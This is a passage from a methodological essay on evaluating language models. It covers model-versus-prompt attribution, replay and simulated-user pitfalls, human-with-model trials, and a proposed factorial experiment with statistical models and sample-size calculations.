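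With the old prompts, the better model raised the score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Prompts adapted to DALL-E 3 accounted for the other 49%. The 49% figure comes from comparing prompts by different people, so it depends on those people having been randomly assigned to a model. If they had chosen their own model, those who picked DALL-E 3 might already have been better at describing pictures.

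The adapted prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2 (p = 0.56), but this does not show that there was none. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.005 to +0.009, which includes a benefit as large as the one on DALL-E 3.

Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which is harmful when the goal is a faithful copy. Anyone testing a model through a commercial product should find out whether the product rewrites prompts, because the rewriting will affect the score.

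The percentages describe one change of image generator on one task, and they don't isolate the effect of scale. The method also applies to text, but a person using a chatbot may work out part of a problem before writing the prompt, and replaying that prompt gives the second model the partial solution too. Researchers should look for partial solutions in replayed prompts and score those prompts separately.

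### How the order changes the split

Let Q(model, prompts) be the average score of a set of prompts on a model. Jahani and colleagues split the total gain as follows:

model effect = Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)

prompting effect = Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)

This changes the model first and the prompts second. Changing the prompts first is equally valid arithmetic, but it can give a very different answer. Suppose the scores are:

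| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 50 | 60 |
| New prompts | 50 | 70 |

If the model changes first, it gets credit for 60 − 50 = 10 points and the prompts for 70 − 60 = 10. If the prompts change first, they get credit for 50 − 50 = 0 points and the model for 70 − 50 = 20. The two answers differ by the statistical interaction, which is

(70 − 60) − (50 − 50) = 10

These 10 points appear only when the new model and the new prompts come together, so neither has a better claim to them.

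The same calculation changes the result for the image generators. If the prompts change first, they account for 0.0020 of the gain, or 12%, and the model accounts for 88%. The interaction is about 0.006, or 37% of the gain, and is probably not just noise. The model effect is fairly precise because each prompt ran on both models, and its reported p-value implies a standard error of at most 0.0015. If the model effect is about as precise for the adapted prompts, the interaction is nearly three times its standard error.

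An interaction can also be negative, when a better model makes careful prompting less necessary. Jahani and colleagues offer a simple formula in which either can happen:

quality = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort put into the prompt. For a user with s = 1, doubling both capability and effort from 0.5 to 1 raises quality from 22% to 63%, while doubling either one alone raises it to 39%. The interaction is 63 − 39 − 39 + 22 = 7 points. If effort instead doubles from 2 to 4, quality starts at 63% and rises to 86% with either change alone and 98% with both, so the interaction is about −12 points. Studies of easy and hard tasks could therefore give conflicting results on whether better prompting helps more with better models, even if people and models behave the same way in both.

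The right order depends on the decision. A company that upgrades its model but keeps its saved prompts needs to know the effect of the new model with the old prompts. A company considering training its staff to write better prompts for its current model needs to know the effect of the prompts on the old model. Some analysts average the two orders, which in the example would give 15 points to the model and 5 to the prompts. This only divides the interaction equally, so it is safer to publish all four scores.

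The same problem affects claims about emergence at every model size. Prompts that people wrote for small models may hide what a large model can do, and prompts refined on a large model may make a small one look worse than it is.

### When later messages answer earlier replies

Replay worked in the picture experiment because the generators had no memory, so every prompt had to make sense by itself. In a conversation, a later message such as "use the second one, but shorter" may depend on the model's earlier replies.

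Suppose a person asks an old model for 17 × 24, gets 398, and replies, "That's wrong, check the tens." If a researcher replays the person's messages to a new model that correctly answers 408, the new model will receive a correction to a right answer. It may then change its answer, and its score will fall because of a mistake that only the old model made. Replay can also help a model unfairly, if the recorded messages contain corrections that its own replies would never have prompted.

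*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing whether a model notices when a simulated user's requirements change over a conversation. In one scenario, a beginner's stock-keeping spreadsheet gradually turns into a system for several shops, and the user then asks for a timetable of a couple of months. In a good reply, the model says that the timetable is no longer realistic.

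The researchers paired a model that had passed a scenario with one that had failed it, each in its own conversation. They then gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, and it passed in 45.8% of cases. When they gave the passing model the user messages from the failing model's conversation, it failed in 54.2% of cases. Models that received the user messages from their own earlier conversations changed their result in only 3.6% of cases.

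The control rules out ordinary randomness in the replies as the main cause, but it doesn't measure how often a result would change if the same model had a new conversation with the same simulated user. Some of the changes may therefore come from having a different conversation, regardless of which model it was recorded with. A stricter control would take a conversation in which the model passed and replay it in a run that the same model had failed.

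Average scores can hide the errors that replay introduces. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 35.0% with replay and 36.5% in live conversations. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average and still reverse which of two models scores higher.

Replaying a user's messages over several turns is safer when they make sense whatever the model replies. The pieces of a sharded problem do, since "he needs 60 altogether" is true after any answer. Li and colleagues relied on this when they changed one earlier reply and replayed the user's remaining messages to the same model.

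### Fixed transcripts

One alternative is to give every model the same fixed conversation and score only the next reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, does this because a recorded follow-up may not make sense if a model's earlier reply differs from the original.

When models are tested on a fixed transcript, they all have the same context, but none of them wrote the earlier replies in it. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) notes that nothing a model writes in this setting changes what it reads later. A model that would have asked a useful question in the second turn gets no credit for it.

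The choice of transcript also affects results. When Chen, Li and colleagues gave models a full conversation from another model that had the opposite result, including that model's replies, more than 60% of results changed in each direction. Researchers who use fixed transcripts should take them from several models and report scores separately for each source.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can respond to what each model writes, so the conversation stays coherent. It also gives every model a user with the same goals and instructions. The main concern is that simulated users may not behave as people would.

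*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. These models were more polite than people and gave more information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Four models specially trained to imitate people made the agent look worse, apparently because they had trouble following their instructions.

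Making a simulator more realistic is hard. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

The choice of user simulator can also affect an agent's score, and this effect can be mistaken for a difference between agents. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

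The researchers also recruited people for 18 of the tasks, which they chose to range from ones the agent never solved with a simulated customer to ones it always solved. On the tasks it had never solved, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers selected the tasks, because they had judged difficulty from only five runs.

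The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Averaging over users can therefore hide a difference as large as the one between two models.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated result should not be trusted.

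### Random assignment of people

Researchers can avoid having to simulate users by assigning real people to models at random. Each person holds a natural conversation, and with enough people, the groups assigned to each model will be similar in skill and patience.

| Method | What is the same for every model | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The user's messages | Whether the messages still fit the replies |
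| Fixed transcript | Everything before the last reply | How the model would have handled the earlier turns |
| Simulated user | The user's goals and instructions | Whether people would behave like the simulator |
| Random assignment | The mix of people, on average | How much of the difference comes from adapted messages |

Random assignment alone gives the scores for old messages on the old model and new messages on the new model, but not the two mixed scores needed to separate the user's contribution from the model's. A researcher can estimate these by letting people practise with one model and then testing half of each group on the other, without telling anyone which model they have. People bring their habits to the other model but write new messages, so the conversations still make sense. Only the first conversation after the switch is useful, and only its early turns if people adapt quickly.

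### People with a model and the model alone

Several randomised studies have also tested the models without users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a very large difference between how the models performed alone and how they performed with users. The study gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses.

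| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model did better than this on conditions and about as well on the level of care.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between user and model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and in many of the others they probably lacked details they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. Many people also left a condition that the model had correctly suggested out of their final answer. People's final choices were right 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the models' suggestions, at 34.0%.

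The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a long list had the same advantage as repeated attempts, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap of about 12 points on the level of care is a fairer comparison because that question allowed only one answer.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated patients, which did much better, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores on the ten medical problems were unrelated to people's scores, so the simulation could not have shown which problems people would find difficult.

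*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 MMLU questions, which makes the comparison with standard benchmarks more direct. It randomly assigned people to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. They answered some questions alone, then others with the model. The table gives results for those who could use the model straight away. The model-alone scores come from prompts that let the model write a free answer.

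| Subject | GPT-4o alone (%) | Person with GPT-4o (%) | Llama alone (%) | Person with Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

On average, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone and by 9 when people used them. The lead fell to 5 points among people who had to try each question themselves first. This is a statistical interaction between the model and the presence of a user.

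Some of the smaller differences are noise. Working alone on college mathematics, people assigned to GPT-4o scored 28% and people assigned to Llama scored 40%, although the model could not have affected those answers.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark, with the person entering the question almost word for word and accepting the model's answer. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which must have lowered this figure. People often left out something important. GPT-4o always answered some questions correctly on its own. When people using it got these questions wrong, the model had given the right answer in only 36% of the conversations.

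*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data from 667 of these people. It estimated each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with a model, adjusting for question difficulty. The correlation between the two abilities was at most about 0.64, so the people who did best alone did not always do best with a model. Using Llama raised accuracy by an estimated 16 points and using GPT-4o raised it by 24, with overlapping margins of error.

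They also conclude that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, but this depends on how the model is tested alone. Their figure of 71% for GPT-4o alone matches its *ChatBench* score when it had to answer with a single letter. When it could write freely, it averaged about 87% on the same questions, compared with about 78% for people using it. The person's contribution is therefore +7 points against the single-letter baseline and −9 against the free-answer baseline. For Llama, the contribution is positive against both. The free-answer baseline is more relevant because people in the study saw full written replies.

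*ChatBench* compares only two models, so it can't show a trend with scale. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to none. Experts graded their work from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, the grade for the models' own answers rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models scored above 6. The grade for people using the models stayed at about 4.35 regardless of training computation (p ≈ 0.85). People improved the weakest models' answers and worsened the strongest models' answers.

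A curve based only on people's work would have shown no growth in ability. However, there were only about 40 people per model, too few to rule out a modest slope. People also earned a fixed amount for each acceptable task, with a bonus for high grades, so some may have preferred to finish quickly.

The flat line does not appear in every trial either. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, which Merali (2024) published under the same main title, each tenfold increase in computation raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and made the work 12.3% faster. A translator can give the model the entire source text and check the result line by line, so less information may get lost.

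## One experiment for scale, training, context and dialogue

Each comparison so far changes one or two things, such as the model's size, its training, the prompt or the user, but some claims involve all of them. For example, a person who has talked with a model for hours may report that the conversation brought out an ability the model otherwise lacks. The cause could be the model's size, its post-training, the amount of text in its context, the information in that text or the exchange of turns. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of these factors, can separate their effects.

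### The claim and the reports behind it

After long exchanges with ChatGPT-4, Vasilaki came to see language models as collective human knowledge, in which "intelligence is evoked through dialogue rather than stored statically". Some replies only echoed, recited or flattered, while others added something new. Vasilaki speculates that the tone and structure of a dialogue affect which parts of the network are activated, an idea researchers could test.

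Vasilaki also accepts that the model does not learn from a conversation and keeps nothing once the text leaves its context. Because the weights stay fixed, the same text in the context gives the same probabilities for the next token, whether the model wrote it or someone pasted it in. That leaves a much narrower claim, that dialogue leads to contexts other prompts seldom produce and that the model can do more with them. This claim is reasonable, and an experiment can test it.

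Users have reported more dramatic cases. *Threshold Behavior and Emergent Identity in Conversational AI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a conversation of over 20 hours in which ChatGPT seemed to raise themes unprompted, kept returning to words such as "threshold" and "resonance", and held its tone through interruptions. ChatGPT wrote the account, and the user who posted it said they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had picked the best evidence. The account doesn't claim consciousness, but it calls for research into whether the behaviour can be replicated.

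*Emergent AI Persona Stability* covers five weeks of near-daily conversation and proposes that the structure of an interaction may matter more than the model's weights. Riddick (2025) describes 500 days with ChatGPT, after which seven other AI systems evaluated the results. The forum LessWrong rejected that report, saying that such submissions almost always have very similar content. This similarity suggests a common cause worth investigating, perhaps shared training or similar prompting.

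Reports like these show that a model produced certain text at least once. If the text solves a problem whose answer is hard to guess, one success proves the model could solve it in that context. The reports don't show how often this happens, whether the model would have failed without the conversation, or which part of the conversation mattered. People seldom write up conversations in which nothing unusual happened. ChatGPT's own account is also poor evidence, because the conversation it describes was in its context and shaped what it wrote.

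Some of the supposed anomalies have ordinary explanations. "Threshold Behavior" describes symbols that persisted beyond the context window, the limit on how much text the model can read at once. If the user or the model repeats a word every few turns, a recent use is always inside the window, so the word can last 20 hours without any other memory.

### How long contexts change behaviour

Experiments confirm that a long context can change a model's behaviour, sometimes abruptly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models of 7B to 9B parameters up to 128 question-and-answer exchanges in which the assistant answered as, for example, a narcissist would. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question the same way. With more exchanges, this probability changed slowly,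 then quickly, then levelled off.

Their formula for this curve uses log-odds, also called the logit, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. After N examples,

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the model's starting inclination and γ and α describe how much each further example adds. Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5.

| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
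|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

This model's behavior would appear to change little and then cross a threshold around the sixteenth example, although the log-odds rise smoothly throughout. Bigelow and colleagues could predict where the crossing would fall, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed points. Their personas allow only two answers and their examples all point the same way, so real conversations will be messier. The researchers supplied both sides of the exchanges, so a threshold of this kind can appear without a live conversation.

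A long context can also give a model a new ability. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and had Llama 3.1 8B read a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. The score was the total probability the model gave to valid next steps, so strict scoring can't have created a jump. The score rose quickly after a critical amount of context, and copying earlier pairs of words could not account for the curve. Shortly before the rise, the arrangement of the words inside the model came to match the grid. However, the model could learn about the grid only from the walk, so the new ability depended on what the text contained.

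The same conversation can seem to change a model suddenly or gradually, depending on what researchers measure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on moral and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5's stated view changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. In a related test with one-sided persuasion, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices of action kept changing as the conversation got longer.

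The researchers also tried to separate content from the rest of the context. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative books, and the rate was still 90% after they hid the 200 sentences most relevant to the question. They attribute the change to the broader framing of the text. That may be right, but long books still contain plenty of political content without those 200 sentences. Each percentage also appears to be based on 30 cases, so one case changes it by more than three points.

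### Self-reports with control prompts

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) ran the closest existing experiment to the forum reports in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told seven models to "focus on any focus itself", let them continue, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. In the three control conditions, they first asked the models to write Roman history, asked them for ideas about consciousness, or gave no first instruction. They ran 50 trials per model in each condition, and an AI judge saw only the final question and answer.

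| Model | No first instruction (%) | Ideas about consciousness (%) | History (%) | Self-referential (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100 | 22 | 82 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

For six of the models, the controls rule out many possible causes of the reports, including the mere mention of consciousness. But they leave one difference untested, because only the self-referential prompt included an instruction to avoid abstract, third-person explanations. A standard denial is arguably such an explanation, so the instruction may have produced some of the reports. A control with the same instruction and a different subject would test this.

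The results for Claude 4 Opus show why one control is not enough, since each control alone would have given a different and seemingly clear answer. The effect was 18 points when measured against the history prompt, 78 points against the prompt about consciousness, and zero against no instruction.

Berg and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with model size and recency. But five of the seven models scored 100%, so the scores can show almost no trend, and the developers haven't published the models' sizes. Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no base models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training, which teaches many models to deny having experiences. The results don't show whether the models' reports are true, but the experiment is a good template for testing what brings out a behaviour.

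### Outcome and scoring

Suppose a user says that after an evening's conversation about codes, a model began to decipher short messages that it could not decipher at the start. Before running anything, the researcher writes down that the outcome will be the share of new coded messages the model deciphers exactly on its first answer. A program generates these messages after the user has made the claim, so none can have leaked. Each message encodes one eight-letter word.

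Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) warn in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* against questions that a model can answer by guessing and bundles of easy tasks that count only if all are right. Asking for a single open answer avoids both problems. The researcher also records letter-by-letter accuracy as a check on exact match, and states the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points.

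Forum claims about identity or tone have no right answer to score against, so they need human or AI judges. The judges should see only the final replies, in random order and without condition labels. Distinctive words can still reveal the condition, so the judges should also be asked to guess it, which will show whether they can identify it.

Scoring replies several times with one AI judge gives little protection against errors particular to that judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored models on emotional support and found that disagreement between different AI judges was about fifteen times as large as the variation when one judge scored the same reply twice. Judges may also share a bias. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built a preference for long answers into simulated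 AI ratings, and the usual measures of agreement with human raters did not detect it. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If conversation makes replies longer, a bias like this will look like an effect of dialogue.

### Models and contexts

The experiment needs at least four models: a small and a large one from the same family, each before and after post-training. Ideally, both sizes were trained on the same text and post-trained with the same recipe. With only one training run at each size, the results apply only to these particular models, and chance in training may explain part of the difference between them. Two sizes can show that the effect of dialogue differs between them, but showing that the effect emerges at some threshold requires several more sizes.

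Comparing stages of one model is worthwhile because comparisons between different models can mislead. Huang, Liu and colleagues first compared different models and concluded that written reasoning made emotional support worse. They withdrew that conclusion after switching reasoning on and off in each of eleven models and finding that none did significantly worse with it on.

Base models continue text and may not treat it as a request, so all four models should get prompts in the same plain format with labelled speakers. The program should cut off any reply where the model starts writing the user's next message.

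Each model then meets every test message after six different contexts.

| Context before the test message | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompt: the instructions alone | | Gives the starting point |
| Padding: neutral text with as many tokens as the conversation | Fresh prompt | Length |
| Unrelated conversation: the same length and number of turns, about gardening | Padding | The form of a conversation |
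| Summary: every fact, hint and method from the talk about codes, without turns | Fresh prompt | Information |
| Fixed transcript: the talk about codes, recorded with another model | Unrelated conversation | The full content, including examples and wording |
| Live scripted dialogue: the same user messages, with the model writing its own replies | Fixed transcript | The model's own part in the conversation |

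Someone who hasn't seen the test messages should write the summary. The user's lines in the live dialogue are scripted, so they must make sense whatever the model replies. If the original user's corrections seem to matter, the experiment also needs real users, who can respond to what the model says.

The program should save each context and send every test message to a new copy of it. Otherwise, earlier test messages and answers would remain in the context and could affect later answers. To test a claim about a threshold in the number of turns, the researcher can save the live conversation after 5, 10, 20 and 40 turns and run the test from each saved point.

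Two further checks test whether the setup works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that compares two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero, and includes changes already known to have an effect. Here the first check is to paste each finished live conversation back into the same model as text. The scores should match the live scores because the context is identical. If they don't, the system may be adding memories or dropping hidden reasoning between turns. The second check is a prompt that reveals the code's rule. If that doesn't raise the score, the test is too hard or too noisy to detect anything.

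### Which pattern supports which cause

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The large models lead by a similar margin after every context | Scale |
| Post-trained models lead after a fresh prompt, and base models catch up after any conversation | Training, mainly in how to respond |
| Padding helps as much as the transcript | Length |
| The unrelated conversation helps as much as the transcript, and padding doesn't help | The form of a conversation |
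| Summary, transcript and live dialogue help equally | Information |
| Transcript and live dialogue help equally, and more than the summary | Content the summary left out, such as worked examples |
| Live dialogue helps more than the transcript | Dialogue, through the model's own replies |
| Live dialogue helps more than the transcript in the large model only | A statistical interaction between dialogue and scale |

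The strong form of the user's claim requires near-zero scores after the first four contexts and a clear rise after the live dialogue. Vasilaki's version requires only that the dialogue reach a useful context that a summary does not reproduce. Vasilaki also suspects that training models to win users' approval flattens their replies. If so, dialogue should affect base and post-trained models differently, which the experiment also tests.

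### The statistical model

Four models and six contexts make 24 cells. A logistic model describes them all on the log-odds scale:

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂T + β₃ST + C + S·C₁ + T·C₂ + ST·C₃ + item + conversation

S is 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one, and T is 1 after post-training and 0 before. C is the effect of the context on the small base model, with the fresh prompt as zero, so it has five values. C₁, C₂ and C₃ also have five values each, which give the change in the context's effect with size, with training, and with both together. The item term accounts for some messages being harder than others, and the conversation term accounts for some live conversations going better than others.

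*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a similar equation. It treats items and prompt wordings as random draws, because researchers want conclusions that extend to new ones, and it treats language models as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommend statistical models of this kind, partly because they also estimate each item's difficulty.

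The statistical model's terms for runs should match the experiment's design. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested whether repeating a statement changes a model's ratings of it. Each statement had its own ten simulation runs, so the analysis nested runs within statements. If one live conversation is used for many test messages, the conversation term applies across items instead. Researchers should use the data to check whether each term is needed. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared several versions of its statistical model and found that a separate term for each run did not improve the fit (p = 0.97), while letting the effect of repetition vary by item improved it considerably.

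An analysis that doesn't account for variation between test items supports narrower conclusions than it seems to. Geng and colleagues found that the effect of persuasion techniques differed between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.0085 for stated views). Their published p-values and effect sizes match an analysis in which the only repeated units are three seeds. The result is therefore good evidence about new runs on the same questions, but much weaker evidence about new questions.

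### Percentage points or log-odds

Suppose dialogue raises the small post-trained model's score from 10% to 20% and the large one's from 50% to 70%. The gains are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the statistical interaction is 10 points. On the log-odds scale, the two gains are almost equal, so the interaction nearly vanishes.

| Measure of the gain | Small model, 10% to 20% | Large model, 50% to 70% | Which gains more |
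|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 20 | Large |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.0 | 1.4 | Small |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.85 | About equal |
| Reduction in failures | 11% | 40% | Large |

In the logistic model restricted to these four cells, the small model with a fresh prompt has log-odds of −2.20. Dialogue adds 0.81, size adds 2.20, and their interaction adds 0.04.

All four measures are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether to deploy the large model wants the difference in percentage points, which is how many more messages per hundred it will solve. Someone worried about a rare and dangerous behaviour may want the ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs. Log-odds are suited to testing whether dialogue has the same effect on both models, with the difference in points arising only because they start from different levels. Bigelow and colleagues'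 results give some support to using log-odds for this. Besides giving the model examples, they changed its behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state. The effects of the vector and the examples added up in log-odds, although in probabilities each seemed to depend on the other.

Other interactions remain when measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. When GPT-5's opponent switched from open debate to supplying information, the share of changed views rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 24.9% to 27.2%. The increase was about 16 points larger for GPT-5, and 0.67 larger in log-odds, so the difference in starting levels doesn't explain the interaction.

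An effect in log-odds calculated from average scores can differ from one estimated by a model with an item term. Suppose half the items on a test have a 12% chance of success and half have 88%, for an average of 50%. If dialogue adds 1.0 to the log-odds of every item, the chances rise to 27% and 95% and the average rises to 61%, but the log-odds of the average rise by only 0.45. Researchers should state which figure they report and publish the raw percentages with it.

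### How many items, runs and conversations

For a cell with success rate p and n independent items, the variance of the score is p(1 − p)/n. The interaction combines four cells, so with 400 items in each its standard error is

√[(0.1×0.9 + 0.2×0.8 + 0.5×0.5 + 0.7×0.3)/400] = 0.042

or 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the 10-point interaction runs from about 2 to 18 points. On the log-odds scale the interaction is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.26, so the interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.54. The data are consistent with no interaction on that scale, and with a fairly large one in either direction.

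Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for choosing the number of items. Adapted to this case, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% level, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where V is the sum in the numerator above, here 0.71. A 10-point interaction needs about 560 items per cell, and with 400 the chance of detecting it is only about 66%. The large model's own gain of 20 points needs about 90 items. Halving the interaction to 5 points raises the requirement fourfold, to over 2,200.

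Using the same items in every cell reduces the standard error, because some of the variation in item difficulty cancels. If answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.3 between any two cells, the standard error falls from 4.2 points to 3.5, and about 400 items are enough.

Repeating the answers improves precision less than adding items does. In Miller's example, where items range evenly from impossible to certain, answering each item four times halves the variance. Four hundred items answered four times are therefore as precise as 800 answered once, and no number of repeats can make them more precise than 1,200 answered once. Repeats also had a limited effect in Kishore's simulated ratings. Five runs with one wording and one judge raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two wordings and two judges raised it to 0.88. Miller also warns against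 reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because this changes the behaviour under study.

Live conversations need a separate sample-size calculation. If m items share a conversation and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance in that cell is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the variance when 20 items share a conversation.

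| Live conversations per model | Items tested from each | Standard error of the interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 400 | 14 |

Forty conversations per model is a sensible compromise. A single conversation provides very little evidence about conversations in general, even if it is long and ends with 400 test messages.

### Reading a full set of results

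These invented scores show how a verdict might look, with 400 messages per cell.

| Context | Small base (%) | Small post-trained (%) | Large base (%) | Large post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompt | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Padding | 3 | 9 | 19 | 49 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5 | 9 | 30 | 48 |
| Summary | 8 | 17 | 46 | 66 |
| Fixed transcript | 14 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Live scripted dialogue | 10 | 20 | 52 | 70 |

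The large post-trained model solved half the messages with a fresh prompt, so it already had the ability. Neither extra length nor an unrelated conversation improved its score. The summary raised the score by 16 points and the live dialogue raised it by 20, a difference within the margin of error. The live dialogue did no better than a transcript of another model's conversation. These results suggest that the discussion of codes contained useful information, which the model could use without having taken part.

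Post-training raised the large model's score by 30 points with a fresh prompt but by only 10 after the transcript, so the transcript provided much of the same benefit. An unrelated conversation raised the large base model's score by 10 points, probably by showing it how an assistant answers. The two post-trained models differed by at least 39 points in every context, about twice the largest gain that any context gave either of them over a fresh prompt. If these were real results, they would be evidence against the idea that the structure of an interaction matters more than the weights, at least for this task.

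Equal scores for the live dialogue and the transcript don't prove that taking part has no effect. The 95% interval for the difference in the large post-trained model is about ±6 points, wider than the 5-point margin the researcher chose at the start. If the true difference is zero, the researcher would need about 1,400 independent messages per cell to have an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 5 points.

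The large base model scored 8 points lower in live dialogue than with the transcript, a difference of 2.3 standard errors. Its own replies may have been less helpful context than the recorded ones. But 24 cells allow 276 pairwise comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The researcher should name the main comparison beforehand and retest a surprising result like this one with new messages.

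### Common errors and their signs

A common error in claims about interactions is to conclude that two models differ because an effect is significant in one but not in the other. With only 50 messages per cell, the small model's rise from 10% to 20% is 1.4 standard errors and the large model's rise from 50% to 70% is 2.1, so only the large model's gain from dialogue is significant. But the difference between the two gains is 10 points, with a margin of error of 23 points either way, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether the gains differ.

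| Error | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Choosing the task after seeing the conversation succeed | The effect shrinks or vanishes on newly generated items |
| Asking all the test items in one continuing conversation | Scores rise with position in the test, whatever the order of the items |
| Counting any success over several turns | The advantage disappears when only the first answer counts |
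| Letting the user's script reveal part of an answer | Live dialogue helps on the items the script touches and on no others |
| Writing the summary with the test items in view | The summary beats the full transcript |
| Testing through a product that stores memories | Pasting a finished conversation into a new session gives a different score from the live version |
| Treating answers from one conversation as independent | Standard errors grow severalfold once the analysis groups answers by conversation |
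| Using a judge who rewards length | The gain appears in the judge's ratings but not in exact match, and is largest where replies grew most |
| Using a test that is too easy for the large model | Its scores sit near 100% in every context, and dialogue seems to help only the small model |
| Mistaking a failure of format for a lack of ability | A base model scores near zero with invalid answers, then improves after any conversation at all |
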